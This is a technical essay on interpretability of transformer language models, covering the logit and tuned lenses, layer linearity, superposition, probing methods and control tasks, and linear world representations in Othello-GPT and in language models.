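The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The post applied the final normalisation and unembedding of the same 48-layer model to vectors from its earlier layers. After the words "GPT-3, an", some layers gave "enormous" or "massive", which are reasonable guesses even though the text continued differently. By the middle of the network, the model's eventual answer was often among the top candidates. But when a text repeated the word "plasma", the lens showed the correct prediction only in the last few layers.

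Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, made clear what the method leaves out. The actual logits are

W_U LN(h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + F_{ℓ+1}(h_{ℓ+1}) + …)

and the logit lens sets every F in this formula to zero. The additive form of the stream gives no reason to expect that to work. The 2020 post itself describes a model that would compute the same function as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and there the lens would produce nonsense. Its explanation for why GPT-2 doesn't do this is about training. Residual connections make it easy to leave the coordinates alone, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small updates over a few large ones. Hewitt likewise suggests that residual connections may make it easier to learn functions that respond well to added vectors, and asks researchers to judge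 such methods by their results.

Those results vary between models. Belrose and colleagues found that on BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often returned the input token instead of a plausible next token in more than half of the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens, and at most layers its average distribution differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are). For comparison, the average distributions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differed by 0.0068 bits.

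The tuned lens corrects the vector before decoding it:

W_U LN(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Belrose and colleagues trained a separate matrix A_ℓ and constant b_ℓ for each layer to bring the tuned lens's output as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. The constant stands in for what the remaining layers add on average, and the matrix corrects for differences in how layers represent features. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. A correction trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, with a modest loss in performance.

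To test whether the model uses the information that the lens reads, they took directions that influenced the lens's predictions and erased them from the vectors at one layer of Pythia 410M. The directions with the largest effect on the lens also tended to have the largest effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that a linear correction can recover much of the eventual prediction from directions the model uses. But it doesn't show that the remaining layers are linear. The lens predicted less well from early layers than from late ones, so the later layers did something the correction couldn't replace.

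### How linear are trained layers?

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well one matrix can turn the vectors at one layer into those at the next. They put the vectors in the rows of two tables X and Y, subtracted the average vector from each table and scaled both tables to a total squared length of one. Their score is

1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

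which is 1 if some matrix A fits perfectly. Across models such as GPT, LLaMA and OPT they report a near-perfect score of 0.99.

Most of this high score comes from the residual connection. Suppose that a layer's output is a tenth as long as the stream vector, and that no linear function of the stream can predict any of it. Using the identity matrix for A leaves an error of 0.01/1.01, so the score is still 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that layers add outputs that are short compared with the stream, and that the score fell significantly once they subtracted each layer's input from its output. They also found that removing some of the most linear layers, or replacing them with linear maps, had little effect on performance. The small effect of removal alone suggests that these layers contributed little.

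*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) gives more precise figures for the MLPs alone, without the residual part. Whipp fitted the best linear map plus constant from each MLP's input to its output and measured how much of the output's variance it explained on held-out text. In the 12-layer GPT-2, this ranged from 99.6% in the third layer to 22% in the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function, but in its second layer the map explained 45% of the variance, compared with 95% in GPT-2's. Replacing that layer's MLP with the map raised perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens the model is choosing between) by 63 in Pythia and 1.1 in GPT-2. How linear an MLP is therefore depends on training as well as design.

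The 95% figure should also be interpreted with caution, because one output coordinate of that GPT-2 layer varies about 100 times as much as a typical one and so has much more influence on the figure. A fit can also be good on average but poor on rare inputs. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that a few tokens had far larger errors than the rest in some layers of OPT-1.3B.

Results also vary between models. In BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions, *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) found that linear maps left 30 to 60% of the variance of the MLP outputs unexplained. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports nearly linear MLPs in the middle layers, where Whipp found GPT-2's least linear ones. It also replaced twelve MLPs with linear maps, one after another, but trained the remaining layers after each replacement. This tests whether a network can adapt to linear MLPs,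 not whether its original MLPs were linear.

### A linear map for one input

Golden's frozen linear map reproduces a model's output for one text, but it differs from the ordinary Jacobian, which describes the response to small changes. For example, the SiLU function, x σ(x), equals 1.762 at x = 2. Freezing σ(x) at its value there, 0.881, gives the linear function 0.881x, which also returns exactly 1.762 at x = 2. SiLU's true slope at that point is 1.091, and multiplying that by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.762. But if x rises to 2.1, SiLU rises by 0.109, as the true slope predicts, whereas the frozen function rises by only 0.088.

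Golden found that in whole models, too, the ordinary Jacobian multiplied by the input embeddings did not reproduce the output. The frozen matrices can still help describe a particular prediction. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most", and a few directions accounted for most of what each token's matrix did. The strongest decoded to words such as "most" and "one". But finding out what the model would do after someone adds a vector requires running it again, because the frozen map fails even for nearby inputs.

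## How can a linear readout work after many nonlinear layers?

A linear readout can work at any depth because only the last step, from an internal vector to a feature, has to be linear. If w · h + b gives the right answer for the vectors h that the model produces, the readout works no matter how many nonlinear layers computed them from the text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the features a network represents are almost certainly nonlinear functions of its input, and that only the map from the features to the internal vector is linear.

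Nonlinear layers can even make a feature linearly readable when it wasn't before.

### The exclusive-or example

The exclusive-or of two yes-or-no features a and b is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a is 1 if a short review contains "not", and b is 1 if its adjective is "bad" instead of "good". The exclusive-or is then 1 for the unfavourable reviews ("bad" and "not good") and 0 for the favourable ones ("good" and "not bad").

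No linear decoder can compute this from a and b. If we write the decoder's output as L(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c, then

L(1, 0) + L(0, 1) = L(0, 0) + L(1, 1)

because both sides equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. A correct decoder would have to be positive in both cases on the left and negative in both cases on the right, which is impossible.

An MLP with two ReLU neurons can do it:

x = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

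| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the residual-stream vector is (a, b, 0) and the MLP adds x, the exclusive-or of a and b, to the third coordinate, giving (a, b, x). The dot product with (0, 0, 1) now gives x, while (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) still give a and b. x is still a nonlinear function of a and b, but a later layer or a researcher's probe can now get it from one dot product. Every other yes-or-no function of a and b can now be read linearly too. For example, (a + b − x)/2 is 1 only if both a and b are 1.

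In a 2024 forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks observed that linear probes can often read the exclusive-or of two features from a language model's vectors, and considered why a model would compute so many of them. N features have about 2^N exclusive-ors if we include combinations of three or more features, which is far more than a model would need. One explanation in the post is that they become readable as a by-product of other computations.

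The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical result that makes it plausible for a linear readout to work after many nonlinear layers. A linear decoder can read whether any two features are both active from a wide layer of ReLU neurons with suitable random weights. It can also read their exclusive-or, which equals a + b − 2(a AND b). Finding an exclusive-or with a linear probe therefore doesn't show that the model learned to compute it.

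Accidental features can also mislead a probe. If b is 0 in every training example, a is identical to x, the exclusive-or of a and b, and the probe could learn either. On new examples with b = 1, a and x have opposite values. In the toy model of *Compressed Computation* (2025), both kinds of feature were readable, but reading the exclusive-or took weights of up to 13.3, compared with 4 for the basic feature. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights would therefore tend to learn the basic feature.

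### Amounts and directions

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a transformer's layers respond nonlinearly to changes in the stream. But in both attention heads and MLPs, the nonlinear function only determines how much they add to the stream, while fixed matrices determine the directions.

In an attention head, the amounts are the attention weights and the fixed matrix is W_OV, the product W_O W_V from the OV circuit. If a source vector contains a feature as zd, where d is its direction and z its strength, and the head gives that position a weight of A, the stream at the destination receives

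A z W_OV d

The direction W_OV d is therefore the same for every text, and the factor A is always positive.

Suppose we scale a readout at the destination so that it gives 1 for W_OV d. A feature with strength 1 then gives 0.8 in a text where the head's weight is 0.8, and 0.3 in a text where the weight is 0.3. Without the feature, the readout gives 0. A threshold of 0.15 detects the feature in both texts, but a threshold of 0.5 misses it in the second. Other information in the stream will shift these values. If it shifts them by at most e in either direction, the readout is at least 0.3 − e with the feature and at most e without it, so the 0.15 threshold still works for both texts as long as e is below 0.15. The feature's strength is harder to recover than its presence, because a value of 0.3 could also come from a strength of 0.375 and a weight of 0.8.

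The averaging loses some information. If the gender feature has strength 1 at "queen" and −1 at "king", the two values cancel in a head that gives both words equal weight. A head also drops any feature whose direction W_OV maps to zero.

Because W_OV d generally differs from d, a probe trained at the source position may fail at the destination. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that feature vectors and readout vectors behave differently when the coordinates change. If we double the first coordinate of every vector, the feature vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but the readout vector (1, 0) must become (0.5, 0) to keep their dot product the same. To compare directions at two points in a model, we therefore need to know how vectors change between them.

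An MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(h) = φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + φ₃u₃ + …

Here φₖ is the activation of neuron k, a nonlinear function of h, and uₖ is the fixed vector along which that neuron writes. In the exclusive-or example, both neurons write along the third coordinate, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −2.

Different neurons may detect the same feature in different contexts. Suppose one neuron responds to English plurals and writes (1, 0), another responds to French plurals and writes (0.6, 0.8), and singular words leave the vector at (0, 0). A linear readout with weights (1, 0.5) gives 1 for both kinds of plural and 0 for singulars, so it works even though the two languages don't share a plural vector. If the neurons instead wrote (1, 0) and (−1, 0), no linear readout could separate plurals from singulars, because the singulars would lie between the two kinds of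 plural.

The residual connection preserves a feature unless a later layer cancels it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues suspected some neurons and attention heads of cancelling features. The neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights. A neuron that detects a direction d and writes −0.9d would reduce the feature to a tenth of its strength. The heads attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in their OV matrices, which would have a similar effect. Both may delete information only in certain contexts.

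*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports evidence that fits this account. Probes could read a word's inflection throughout the models, but the word's identity became harder to read in later layers. In the middle layers, probes for identity had an accuracy of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream and only 0.2 to 0.4 on the outputs of attention heads, as one would expect if information about the current word mostly stays in the stream instead of passing through attention. The decline in later layers shows that the residual connection doesn't guarantee that a feature stays readable.

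Normalisation subtracts the vector's average and divides by a positive number s that depends on the input. The subtraction doesn't affect a readout whose weights sum to zero. If that readout also has no added constant, and we leave aside the learned scale and shift, normalisation just divides its result by s. A result of 3 becomes 2 if s is 1.5, and 0.5 if s is 6. Because s is positive, the sign stays the same, so a threshold of zero still works, but a threshold of 1 would miss the feature when s is 6. A yes-or-no feature with strengths 1 and −1 is therefore easier to read after normalisation than one with strengths 1 and 0, which needs a threshold above zero.

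### More features than dimensions

The exclusive-or needed a third coordinate, but if every feature a model computes took up a whole dimension, a stream with 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 4,096 features. Superposition lets it hold more by giving features nearly orthogonal directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to studies of word embeddings, including work by Arora and colleagues on word senses.

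It works because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. In n dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose that each feature has a random unit vector aⱼ and that we read feature 1 by taking the dot product with its own vector:

a₁ · h = z₁ + Σ zⱼ (a₁ · aⱼ)

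where the sum runs over all the other features. Shi and colleagues call the sum cross-talk. If 50 other features are active with strength 1, it has 50 terms with random signs, which largely cancel out. Its typical size is √50/64, or about 0.11. The readout gives about 1 when the feature is active and about 0 when it isn't, give or take 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 is 4.5 standard deviations away from both, so it gives the wrong answer about three times in a million. With a million features in the model and 50 of them active, we would expect about three false detections.

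The number of active features matters much more than the total number. If 500 are active, the noise rises to 0.35 and the threshold gives the wrong answer for about 8% of all features.

Training can't improve much on random directions by spreading the vectors more evenly. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit for the average squared dot product between d unit vectors in n dimensions:

(d − n) / (n(d − 1))

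For a million vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the square root of this limit is 0.0156, the same as for random vectors to four decimal places. Training can still determine which features overlap. The estimate of 0.11 assumes random signs. If all 50 active features had a dot product of +1/64 with a₁, the noise would add up to 0.78 and cause a false detection. Related features tend to occur together in real text, so their arrangement could make a readout much better or much worse than it would be with random vectors.

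The threshold is also essential. In the example with a million unrelated features, a linear decoder without a threshold can explain at most about 0.4% of the features' variance on average, because the vector has only 4,096 dimensions. Each feature is active in only 50 cases out of a million, so even slight noise in the other cases outweighs the signal. Applying the threshold removes nearly all of that noise and raises the explained variance to about 94%. Low explained variance from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

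A neuron in the next MLP can apply such a threshold in one step. For example, ReLU(a₁ · h − 0.5) is zero for nearly every text without the feature and about 0.5 for texts with it. An OV circuit has no threshold, so an attention head copies the noise along with the feature.

### Whether training finds such directions

The 2022 paper on toy models tested whether a small network would learn superposition by itself. Elhage and colleagues generated lists of artificial features, each of which was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list x into a shorter vector h and then reconstruct it:

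h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature vectors, and multiplying by the transposed matrix Wᵀ reads the features with the same vectors. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers designated as more important. For comparison, they trained a version without the ReLU.

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the version without the ReLU always stored the 5 most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. The ReLU version did the same when features were usually active. As features became rarer, it stored more features than it had dimensions. The pattern was similar with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

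One experiment gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored two of them. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In the opposite pairs, two features share one dimension, so that h = z₁ − z₂. The network reads them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), which is correct unless both are active. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active 5% of the time, the ReLU readout explains 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder explains 50%, however rare the features are, because it can't map h = −1 and h = 0 to the same value.

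The pentagon also produces positive noise. If one feature is active with strength 1 and all five vectors have length 1, the dot products are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two vectors further away. The ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.31 removes the positive noise too, but it lowers the active feature's value from 1 to 0.69. Trained networks used negative biases in this way to filter out small noise.

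The experiment proves that gradient training can produce superposition, but its artificial features were independent of one another, and Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far the results generalise to real networks. The arrangement of feature vectors also depends on the data. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), networks trained on equally common features sometimes arrange them so that all pairs of vectors overlap about equally. When some features are more common than others, only the common ones are arranged this way. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines correlated features and divides those in superposition into ones that a linear decoder can recover and ones that need a nonlinear decoder.

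Real language models provide some indirect evidence. The average squared dot product of random vectors is 1/n, so if interference causes most of a model's errors, its loss should fall in proportion to 1/n as the stream gets wider. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and co-authors compared this prediction with open language models in 2025 and found that the loss fell roughly as 1/n^0.91. This is close to the prediction, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

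### How many features fit

The calculation with 50 active features describes a typical combination. Garg and colleagues' k² result for linear decoders applies to a stricter requirement, that the readout must work for every combination of at most k active features.

To see where k² comes from, suppose that no two feature vectors have a dot product larger than μ. Then k active features can shift a readout by at most kμ, so an error below ε is certain if μ is at most ε/k. For m random vectors whose coordinates are all ±1/√n, this holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

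n = (2/μ²)(2 log m − log δ)

Replacing μ with ε/k puts k² in the numerator. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the formula with δ = 0.01 gives μ = 0.125. Any three active features can shift a readout by at most 0.38, which is safe with a threshold of 0.5, but four could shift it by slightly more than 0.5. Using this bound to guarantee correct readouts for every combination of 50 features would take about 645,000 dimensions, even though a typical combination of 50 causes almost no errors in 4,096 dimensions.

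Garg and colleagues also proved that choosing the vectors more cleverly can't help much. Their proof uses a table of the dot products between every readout vector and every feature vector. The table's rank is at most n, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1 for the readouts to work. If n is too small, a theorem by Alon implies that every large enough group of features contains a pair with substantial interference. A result about graphs then implies that there is one readout that at least 2k other features each shift by more than ε/k. At least k of those features shift it in the same direction, so a text with exactly k of those produces an error larger than ε.

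Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't substantially raise this limit for yes-or-no features. The ReLU mattered more in the toy models, where it made superposition possible, because the two studies measure success differently. In the toy models, a value of −1 for an inactive feature counts as an error until the ReLU changes it to 0. Garg and colleagues only require the value to be on the correct side of a threshold, so −1 is already correct without the ReLU.

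### Computing the features

A vector with n dimensions could store exponentially many features, but the layers before it don't have enough weights to compute that many arbitrary ones. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs between pairs of features. Specifying d outputs in a particular order takes about d log d bits, and the weights have to hold all this information. If the network has a fixed number of n × n layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, d can grow no faster than n²/log n.

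Some sets of features can be computed with fewer neurons. Hänni and co-authors (2024) connect each ReLU neuron to a random selection of features and give it a bias of −1. The neuron is then active only if at least two of its features are, like the second neuron in the exclusive-or example. Averaging all the neurons connected to both a and b gives a readout of a AND b. Other pairs of active features sometimes activate some of these neurons, but the average hardly changes if few features are active at a time.

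Over many layers, small errors could build up until the readouts fail. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two ways of preventing this. Hänni and co-authors follow each computing layer with one that corrects errors, while Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after every stage. Two ReLU neurons are enough to clean up a value r:

2 ReLU(r − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(r − 0.75)

This gives exactly 0 if r is 0.25 or less and exactly 1 if r is 0.75 or more, so values of 0.11 and 0.89 become 0 and 1. The nonlinearity keeps a linear readout accurate here, which a network made only of linear maps couldn't do. However, mathematicians designed both schemes, and neither shows that language models learn anything similar.

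Interference also makes a model's weights harder to interpret. If a later neuron reads one feature, its virtual weights to nearly all the others will be small but not zero. Most of these weights have no effect on a single text, where only the active features matter, but they all appear in a table of weights that covers all possible texts. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole, and say they traced computations on one text at a time mainly to avoid it.

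### Why features need not be linear

This shows that a linear readout is possible after any number of nonlinear layers, and that it takes later layers little computation. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly represented feature in a single step, which it generally can't do if the feature is represented nonlinearly. But a model can also use a feature that no linear decoder can read.

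Suppose that a model stores a word's position in the sentence as a single coordinate t, with values 1, 2, 3 and so on. No linear decoder can tell whether the word is third, because 3 lies between 2 and 4. The next MLP can still find out, using three neurons:

ReLU(t − 2) − 2 ReLU(t − 3) + ReLU(t − 4)

This is 1 if t is 3 and 0 for every other whole number. If only one later layer depends on whether a word is third, the model may gain little from storing the answer as a separate direction.

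Elhage and colleagues accept that nonlinear representations are possible, but say their intuition is that these are generally inefficient for neural networks. They also note that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. The coordinate t, for example, represents position linearly but represents the feature "is third" nonlinearly.

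## Which features have been found as directions in residual streams, and which have not?

Researchers have found directions for every board square in an Othello model, and for sentiment, truth and the latitude of cities in language models. Weekdays and months seem to lie on circles and numbers on a helix, rather than along single directions, and some small recurrent networks represent features by magnitude alone. Whether a feature looks linear also depends on how one defines it. The Othello model's representation of the board looked nonlinear until Neel Nanda replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours".

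### Probing layer by layer

Linear probes come from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the vectors at each layer of a network, without changing the network. For ResNet-50, a network with residual connections, they trained the probes to name the object in a photograph. The probes' error rate was 99% on the raw input and 31% at the last layer measured, and it fell at nearly every step in between.

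A linear probe measures how accessible a feature is, so a low score doesn't mean that the information is missing. A layer can't add information about a photograph that its input didn't contain, but it can make existing information easier for a linear probe to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a lion, shown once as a picture and once as a page of hexadecimal codes. The codes hold more information, but a person couldn't quickly recognize the lion from them.

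They also probed a small handwritten-digit network before training. Its random layers alone cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%, with the biggest gain at the first ReLU. A probe can therefore do well on a feature the network never learned, so a fair test compares the trained network with an untrained one.

In language, the best-known early example is the structural probe of John Hewitt and Christopher Manning (2019), which looks for grammatical structure. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The queen wore a crown", "queen" and "crown" both depend on "wore", "the" depends on "queen" and "a" on "crown". The probe is a matrix B, trained so that

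|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of links between words i and j

The squared distance makes sense if each link is a feature with its own direction. Let "wore" be (0, 0, 0, 0), "queen" (1, 0, 0, 0), "crown" (0, 1, 0, 0) and "the" (1, 0, 1, 0). The difference between "the" and "crown" is (1, −1, 1, 0), whose squared length is 3, and the path from "the" through "queen" and "wore" to "crown" has three links. So vectors that are sums of features can encode a whole tree, although no single direction corresponds to "distance in the tree". Hewitt and Manning kept the probe linear so that it couldn't learn to parse by itself. Lee and colleagues note that the pair didn't set out to test a hypothesis about linearity.

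### What a probe can learn by itself

Even a linear probe can learn a lot without help from the model. Suppose we have d + 1 vectors with d coordinates each, and we give each a label yᵢ of 1 or −1 by tossing a coin. The probe reproduces the labels if

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every i. These are d + 1 equations with d + 1 unknowns, namely the d weights and the constant. They have a solution for any labels as long as the points are in general position, which for three points in a plane means that they don't lie on one line. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) with labels 1, −1 and 1, the solution is w = (−2, 0) and b = 1.

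A probe on a 4,096-dimensional stream can fit any labels on 4,097 examples. With more examples, it fails on some labellings, but a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that it can still fit half of all possible labellings of 8,194 examples.

Scoring probes on examples kept out of training solves this problem. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained probes on the 1,024-dimensional vectors of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to tell 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions. The probe classified 99.75% of the held-out prompts correctly when trained with the real labels, and 49%, about chance, when trained with random ones.

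That score still doesn't show that the probe detects anything about reasoning, because it could be detecting little more than vocabulary. In Nabi's first version of the data, prompt length alone predicted the label with about 96.5% accuracy, since the mathematics problems were longer than the trivia questions. After the prompts were matched for length, a classifier given only the set of words in each prompt still reached 96%.

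*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for one version of this problem. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model. Most words have a usual part of speech, so a probe could identify the word and use a memorised tag. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't prevent this, because they contain mostly the same words. They therefore trained the same probes on a control task, which assigned each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random. A probe could predict these tags only from the identity of the word.

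| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

They call the difference selectivity. The MLP's extra 0.1 points on real tags mean little, given how well it memorises random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy, whereas dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

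The linear probe's 71.2% on the control task shows that even a linear probe can memorise. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't perfectly imitate the real one. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the control task only memorises.

Later researchers have adapted the idea to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which vectors from a model's written-out reasoning would correct its answer when inserted into a run without such reasoning. Vectors from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. To account for this, the control shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position. Probes were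 scored on the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is chance. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

A probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is in the vector. Finding out whether the model uses it requires changing the vector and seeing how the output changes.

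### Black and white, mine and yours

Work on Othello combined both steps. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "C5", without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the rate was still only 0.02%, so the model hadn't just memorised games.

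To test whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network (26.7%). Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues also used the nonlinear probes to edit the model's vectors, adjusting a vector step by step until the probe's output matched a changed board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the new board, so it seemed to have a nonlinear code for the board and to use it.

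Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe was doing some of the computation itself. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes finding a neuron that responded to white on D1 and black on E2 at odd moves, and to the reverse at even moves. The model plays both sides, and black's legal moves become white's if every disc changes colour, so "mine" and "yours" are simpler categories for the model than "black" and "white".

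Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the labels systematically. The table gives the accuracy at three of the eight points they measured, from early to late, and the best accuracy at any point:

| Probe and labels | First | Third | Fifth | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 74.9% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
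| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 93.3% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

The 62–75% in the first row is their own figure, while the error rates in the 2022 paper correspond to 77–80%. Either way, the linear probes had learned hardly anything about colour. Roughly half the squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would get about 50% + 25% = 75%.

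Why the coin toss? Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black, is then

colour = m × t

If the model stores m along a direction, a probe that reads that direction gives the right colour at every black turn and the wrong one at every white turn. Reversing the probe's sign only swaps which turns it gets right. The colour is an exclusive-or of m and t, which a hidden layer of ReLU neurons can compute, as in the review example with "not" and "bad". Nanda thinks the nonlinear probes did this. In support, he reports that a linear probe trained only on odd or only on even moves was almost perfect, and worked reasonably well on the other moves once he flipped its output.

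Adding the new directions to the residual stream also changed the model's predictions as intended. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" vector for that square at every layer. In 1,000 positions, they counted as errors the legal moves on the edited board that the model missed and the illegal moves that it predicted. The average was 2.72 errors without any edit, 0.12 with the earlier step-by-step method and 0.10 with addition. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

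They also traced where the direction for empty squares comes from. They multiplied each move's embedding by the OV circuits of the first-layer heads, which gives what those heads write when they attend to that move. The result pointed almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine of −0.862. The model can thus mark a square as occupied with a single copying step. Accuracy in classifying whether a square was empty rose from 76.8% before the first attention layer to 98.9% just after it.

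The model doesn't choose moves only from its record of the board. In the second half of a game, its predictions of legal moves were often entirely correct at an earlier layer than its record of the board was. Editing this record still changed the predicted moves in these late positions (0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without an edit). Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one way to find legal moves, including simpler rules that are enough when few squares are empty. Their edits had to cover enough layers to work, possibly because later layers could otherwise still use the original information.

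Other researchers have since built on the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies, from 90.8% to 99.5%, and success with a linear probe on a single-layer model. The original analysis used a separate set of directions for every square, treating "mine on C5" and "mine on C6" as unrelated. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) shows that the directions can be built by combining a vector for the square with a vector for the disc's owner.

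The episode strengthens the linear hypothesis because it confirmed a risky prediction. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the representation would turn out to be linear, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both the 2022 and the 2023 paper, had expected a nonlinear one. The episode also exposes a weakness, because if every failed probe can be blamed on the wrong labels, no failure counts against the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call that a nonlinear code for distance, or a linear code for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

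### Directions in language models

Researchers can compare what a model represents with the known state of a board, but nobody has a complete list of the features a language model ought to track, so the evidence for language models comes one feature at a time.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2024) looked for a truth direction in Llama 2 models, using short statements that are plainly true or false, such as statements about which country a city is in. The models' internal vectors for true and false statements separated along a linear direction, most clearly in the middle layers. This direction could easily have represented how plausible the text was, since true statements are more common than false ones, so Marks and Tegmark included negated statements, where the plausible-sounding version is often false. They also got the models to treat false statements as true by altering the vectors during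 a run.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) probed for quantities instead of yes-or-no features. Linear probes on Llama 2 and Pythia models recovered the latitude and longitude of places, and dates such as the release of a book. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, describes the readout as robust across prompts. Accuracy levelled off about halfway through the network. Here "linear" means that moving twice as far north moves the readout twice as far, which is more than a classifier needs. This proportionality can't hold everywhere for longitude. Fiji and Samoa are neighbours, but most of Fiji has a longitude near 178 and Samoa's is near −172, so a single linear readout has to put them at opposite ends of its range.

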